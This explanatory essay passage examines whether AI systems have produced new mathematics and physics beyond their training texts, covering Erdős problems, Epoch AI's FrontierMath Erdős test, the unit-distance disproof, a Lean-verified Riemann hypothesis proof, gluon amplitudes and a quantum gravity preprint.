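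Even if a test supplied no concepts, changing the laws would prevent a model from recalling the answer but not a method for finding it. A modern model's training data includes accounts of how Einstein stopped treating time as the same for everyone. If testers simulated a world in which observers disagreed about some other quantity, the model could try the same method. Only a historical-cutoff model lacks that example. This advantage does not make the test an unfair measure of whether today's models could contribute to physics, because physicists since 1905 have had the same example and learn such methods from earlier work. But a pass would not show that the literature of 1904 was enough to derive special relativity.

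## New results in mathematics and physics

Unsolved problems are a more reliable way to test a model on answers missing from its training text than altered laws or early training cutoffs, because nobody has written the answers down. By December 2026, AI systems had solved many such problems in mathematics, and proof-checking programs had confirmed some of the solutions. Systems trained largely on human text have therefore produced knowledge that no text contained. They have produced fewer results in physics, mostly calculations within established theories. Experts have not yet identified a clearly new concept or principle that an AI system introduced in either subject.

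### A test on open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. The problems are a poor measure of AI unless someone sorts them first. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

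Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more careful test. The research organisation asked Bloom to choose unsolved problems he considered important and difficult, and he chose 68. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, but could use algebra software and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

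GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It solved one problem in all six attempts, so its success there was not a lucky guess. It made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

One of the five concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384.

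By the end of October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had solutions, many of them from a large release by OpenAI. These solutions are unusually good evidence that a model went beyond its training texts. According to Epoch AI, nobody had solved any of the problems before August, and as of 29 October no tested model had a published knowledge cutoff later than June.

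Google DeepMind reported a similar success in 2026. Its researchers combined language models with Lean and solved nine of Erdős's problems, two of which had been open for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The Lean check is good evidence that the proofs are valid. However, a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, because mathematicians had never seriously attempted many of the problems on Bloom's list.

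### From a grid of points to a counterexample

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures. This one concerns the unit-distance problem, which is to determine how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company found the disproof while evaluating the model.

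On a large square grid of n points spaced 1 apart, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so almost 2n pairs are at distance 1. In 1946 Erdős got more pairs from the same grid by choosing a different length as the unit. If the unit is √65 spacings, for example, a step of one unit can go 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Counting swaps and reversed directions, there are 16 such steps, which gives almost 8n pairs.

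These steps come from factorising. If i is the square root of −1, mathematicians can write the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor of 5 and one of 13 gives

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

and both results are √65 from zero. Including the prime 17 as well doubles the number of steps to 32. But the unit is then √1105 spacings, or about 33, so the grid must be much wider before most steps end inside it. For this reason the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed δ greater than 0, he expected every sufficiently large set of n points to have fewer than n^(1+δ) unit pairs.

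OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit for one fixed δ. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Replace the numbers a + bi with a larger number system, in which each number corresponds to a point in each of d separate planes.
2. In a suitable system, a prime splits into d pairs of factors instead of one pair. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^d combinations. Some are unusable, but enough remain that the number of steps with length 1 in every plane grows like A^d, where A is greater than 1.
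3. The number of points needed, n, grows like B^d. Each point therefore has about A^d = n^δ neighbours, where δ = ln A/ln B, and this δ stays the same however large d becomes.
4. Draw the points of just one of the d planes. The steps still have length 1, so an ordinary plane now contains about n^(1+δ) unit pairs.

For example, if each extra plane multiplied the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours by 1.1, δ would be about 0.014. The third step works only if the numbers do not become too sparse as d grows. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to construct an endless series of systems with this property, and the model applied that knowledge to a problem in geometry.

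The proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI notes that a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. Professional mathematicians had tried the problem too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, wrote that the model relied on "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he did not think any human should get credit for the solution.

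### From ten results to hundreds

Larger announcements followed. They differ in how much people contributed and in how far anyone has checked them.

| Result, 2026 | Who chose the problem | What the model did | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | OpenAI | Found proofs and counterexamples | Lean; no peer review at release |
| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI | Produced a solution | Experts thought it correct in November but had not finished vetting it |
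| 722 manuscripts, October | OpenAI | Found the arguments and wrote most of the text | Lean for many; OpenAI corrected or withdrew some |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Developed a proof with him | Lean, with several independent checkers |

The August results came from GPT-6 Astra. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that even when a proof has a Lean certificate, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. They also have to find out where the ideas came from. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

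The success rate behind these results is also unknown. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but that the company had not disclosed their number or cost. Epoch AI's test is more informative about the success rate because it counts every failure.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for a moving fluid always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or a flow that starts smoothly can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's announcement started a dispute over credit, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that even a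 rumour of someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort on the same problem. People's unpublished work may therefore influence which problem a company gives its model, even if the model finds the proof without their help.

Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Clay Institute requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, so no one could have won the prize by the end of the year.

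The October release contained 722 manuscripts, but the number of results is hard to count. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, while Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports more than 350 findings. Several manuscripts can deal with one finding. For example, two concern a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 describes how closely the prime numbers follow a simple average pattern. One formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498, a difference of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error of this estimate for primes below x is always less than

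√x ln x/(8π)

once x is larger than a few thousand. For one million, this limit is about 550.

Riemann worked with the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

and which mathematicians can extend to other values of s. The places where the function equals zero determine the error in the count of primes. Riemann's hypothesis says that, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

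OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. kwnorton explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that one manuscript rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8, and the other rules them out above 11/12. A boundary at 7/8 limits the error in estimating the number of primes below 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10¹². But nobody had previously proved any fixed boundary below 1. Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said in October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct.

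On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked out with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, giving four reasons.

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had examined it.
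2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third condition guards against a proof of an easier statement with the same name, and the fourth against software errors. A small part of Lean's code, the kernel, does the final check by testing each step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that the same bug is unlikely to appear in several separately written kernels. The hypothesis is therefore as well established as a theorem can be before people understand its proof. The weaker October statements follow from it, though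 this does not show that OpenAI's arguments for them are sound.

Claude's share of the discovery is less clear. Quanta Magazine says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes Alpöge's timeline of work in October and November and credits Claude with suggesting a particular length for a chain of constructions in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not mastered some of the mathematics. The proof was therefore a joint effort, but neither Alpöge's plan nor Claude's contribution is open to proper inspection yet.

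Brian Conrey, a specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, said before the check that he did not think any human was about to find such a proof (Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*). But on the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, said that Masullo's proof takes a completely different approach and has no major gaps (Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). If it holds up, people could also have reached the theorem by another route.

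### How a verifier takes a model past its texts

A language model trained on many proofs assigns some probability to valid proofs that nobody has written. A single long attempt may have only a tiny chance of being valid, because an error at any step invalidates the proof. A verifier can pick out the rare valid proofs, as automatic tests picked out talkie's working Python programs.

A verifier helps even more when the model can break a problem into parts. Suppose a proof needs three intermediate theorems, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of proving each one in a single attempt. Its chance of proving all three at once is one in a million. But if Lean checks them separately, the model can keep each theorem that passes and build on it safely, so it needs on average 100 attempts at each, or 300 in total. The model also has to find the right intermediate theorems, which is difficult and which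 the verifier cannot do for it.

Reinforcement learning can make this improvement permanent. Developers often reward a model for correct answers but penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With a reward of 1 for an accepted proof, 0 for a failure and a penalty of strength β, the best possible result of the training is

q′/(1 − q′) = e^(1/β) × q/(1 − q)

where q is the model's chance of writing a valid proof before training and q′ is its chance afterwards. If β is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, so a chance of 0.1 per cent becomes 13 per cent. The model can then attempt problems that were out of reach before, and its own accepted proofs serve as examples that no person wrote. AlphaZero improved through a similar loop, with the rules of the game as its verifier.

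In the formula, q′ is zero if q is zero, so this training can only make an answer more likely if the model already produces it occasionally. Human writing therefore still matters, because it determines which arguments the model is likely to try. The models in Epoch AI's test received no further training, but they could revise their work after Lean rejected a step.

### Calculations in particle physics

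Much theoretical physics also consists of deducing results from agreed equations, and AI systems have made progress there. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicist Andrew Strominger took OpenAI a problem about gluons that he and his collaborators had failed to solve. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists describe a collision of gluons with an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size determines how likely an outcome is.

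Each gluon spins in one of two directions relative to its motion, which physicists label plus and minus. Textbooks gave an argument that the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if exactly one gluon is minus and the rest are plus. The team found that the argument fails for some special arrangements of the gluons' momenta. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions soon became very complicated. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A more powerful internal model then ran for 12 hours and proved the formula, and the physicists spent a week checking the work by hand.

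The formula had not appeared in any text, and Strominger said of the human team, "Maybe we'd have never gotten it." Alex Lupsasca, one of the four physicists, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI, but he works for OpenAI. People had chosen the question, found the gap in the textbook argument and calculated the cases the model generalised from. The result is also part of the existing theory of gluons. The special arrangements require complex momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no particle accelerator could produce them.

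In October 2026, the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, then a visitor at OpenAI, released a longer work with GPT-6 Astra. The Standard Model is the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity. To define it exactly, physicists replace continuous space with a lattice of points, but the lattice causes trouble for particles whose left- and right-spinning forms behave differently. Martin Lüscher solved a simple case of this problem in 1998. In a statement reproduced in Peter Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig says that he proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result, revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and arrived at an "Astra-led proof". Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, compares Astra to a mathematical collaborator. He had not followed the details of the proof, but Astra ran checks on it, including some with the proof checker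 Lean.

Results are similar on tests with fixed answers. Sky News Arabia reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. The model disagreed with some of the experts' solutions, and when the researchers rechecked these, they found small errors in their own calculations. The model could not have recalled the answers, because the problems were unpublished, but it could have learned the methods from similar problems.

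Researchers at Yale and elsewhere also found errors in published tests. They reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks and found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* Most of the other answers were marked wrong because of ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers or faulty grading. One model's score on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, rose from about 32 to 94.4 per cent. But the higher score covers only the 54 problems the researchers kept, and it counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right. A model with an independent 50 per cent chance of being right on each attempt would score about 94 per cent this way.

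The re-grading shows that low scores were poor evidence that the models lacked knowledge of physics. It does not show that they can make discoveries, because somebody had already defined each problem and knew its answer. John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but he thinks interesting physics begins with something confusing that a physicist has to build a model for. The physicist Suvrat Raju told reporters that the models lack the taste to choose a worthwhile question, and Shalyt and colleagues give a similar diagnosis.

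### A preprint on quantum gravity

The most ambitious claim in physics came on 25 November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI with a Stanford affiliation, released the preprint *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He wrote that he had collaborated closely with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. He aimed to describe gravity by the rules of quantum mechanics, which physicists have been trying to do for about a century.

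The usual approach starts from a fixed spacetime and treats gravity as small ripples on it, in the form of particles called gravitons. At high energies, its calculations give infinities that physicists cannot remove. Chandrasekaran begins instead with a causal diamond, the region between the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), he first solves the constraints of general relativity classically on the diamond's boundary, which leaves a smaller set of independent quantities. He then turns these into quantum quantities.

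The preprint reports a finite amplitude for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons, although expanding the same result in powers of the gravitational constant produces the usual infinity. A toy integral shows how both can be true:

∫₀^∞ dk/[(1 + k)(1 + Gk)] = ln(1/G)/(1 − G)

For G = 0.01, the integral is about 4.65. Expanding it in powers of G gives ∫ dk/(1 + k) as the first term, which is infinite. The total can therefore be finite even where the usual method fails. But many expressions are finite, so being finite does not show that an expression describes gravity.

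Chandrasekaran also derives the known formula for the entropy of a black hole (a quarter of its surface area, in suitable units) and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. These checks are necessary, but passing them is weak evidence that the theory is right, because both results were already in the literature and rival approaches had also reproduced the entropy formula.

Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* lists gaps that the preprint acknowledges: it covers only space without matter, relies on an unproved step to establish that the required quantum states exist, and predicts nothing that anyone can now measure. A critic cited in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* adds that the preprint assumes the laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates, a central symmetry of general relativity, without showing that any consistent quantum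 theory of this kind has that symmetry. This may be the most important objection, because reconciling that symmetry with quantum mechanics is a large part of the original problem.

Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects other reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the work solves none of the serious problems and does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity. Claude also found about a dozen problems when he used it to review the preprint. Oppenheim supports a rival theory, but his objections do not depend on it. Woit dismissed the preprint as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI. The physicist Hontas Farmer found no testable hypotheses in it and much overlap with published ideas. Nirmalya Kajuri was more struck by the amount of calculation, which he thought would once have taken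 years.

### What a computer can and cannot check

Nobody could settle the argument over the preprint in a day, the way Lean's users settled the one over the Riemann hypothesis. Lean could check the preprint's mathematics if somebody formalized it, and might find an inconsistency. If it found none, physicists would know only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Newton's mechanics would pass the same check, although it gives wrong answers for fast particles. Unlike a theorem, which only has to hold for the mathematical objects its axioms describe, a physical theory has to match the physical world.

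A theory can match existing observations for poor reasons, and this can happen in more ways when an AI system produces the theory. A physicist writing for Science 2.0 asks whether the observation was in the training data, whether the developers used it to improve the model, and how many candidate theories they tried before one fitted. The physicist proposes a stronger test, in which the system publishes a numerical prediction with its uncertainty before the measurement exists, and independent experimenters then check it. No AI-produced theory had passed such a test by December 2026.

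Experiments can act as a verifier. The News International describes work in Logan Wright's group at Yale, where Claude controls the shape of laser pulses aimed at rubidium atoms and collects the results. One night can produce results that would take people a week. The model acts only through language and code, but the experiments provide data that no text contains. People built the apparatus and chose what it would vary, so the model can discover how the atoms respond to pulses but is unlikely to find reason to doubt the theory behind the equipment.

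When models write theory faster than people can check it, human judgement becomes the limiting factor. Sky News Arabia reports a trial in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, which people then needed weeks to verify. Chandrasekaran himself said in October that people must judge whether results outside formal proof are legitimate or relevant, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

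### New theorems and new concepts

The mathematical results refute the human ceiling even if the standard is the combined knowledge of all the authors. No one knew the answer to the unit-distance problem, and Tsimerman's failed attempt shows that trying was not enough to find it. The results do not refute the narrower argument about systems that only predict text, because these systems also had reinforcement learning or a proof checker. They fit Silver and Sutton's view that feedback from outside the text is what lets a system go further. They also count against any claim that mathematical discovery requires senses or a body.

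People who think AI only recombines existing ideas can cite the proofs themselves. The unit-distance disproof combined an old geometric method with known number theory, and two of the August results used other people's recent ideas. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said OpenAI's work on the weaker Riemann statement used many things people had already "toyed with" but had not put together.

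The recombination argument describes the proofs fairly, but it is a weak objection to calling them discoveries, because mathematicians build most of their own proofs from known parts. In March, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The unit-distance disproof made such a connection for a different problem. The recombination argument is stronger when applied to theories. Einstein also worked with equations already in print, but he changed what physicists meant by time. None of the new results whose arguments mathematicians have understood so far changes a basic concept in a comparable way.

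Of these results, only the Riemann proof might contain a new theory. Keating thinks it uses "completely different ingredients", while his Oxford colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell whether it contains a deep new theory or uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said that "we just don't know what the proof is". Claude's account in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to release it. The experts who read his four-page summary could not understand it.

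The Lean files must contain many definitions that are not in Mathlib, but most will be bookkeeping. A definition would count as a new concept if it made other proofs shorter or let mathematicians ask questions they could not ask before, as negative numbers did for subtraction. People could look for one by removing a definition from the files to see how much longer the proof becomes, then trying the definition on different problems. They had barely begun this work at the start of December.

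The answer is clearer in physics. The gluon formula and Craig's proof develop accepted theories, and Chandrasekaran's preprint starts from general relativity and quantum mechanics and keeps the principles of both. Exame reports that, in Chandrasekaran's description of how he works with AI, the scientist chooses the question and sets the physical assumptions, and the model helps with calculations, alternative approaches and the review of arguments. Even if his theory survives its critics, a person will have supplied its physical starting point.
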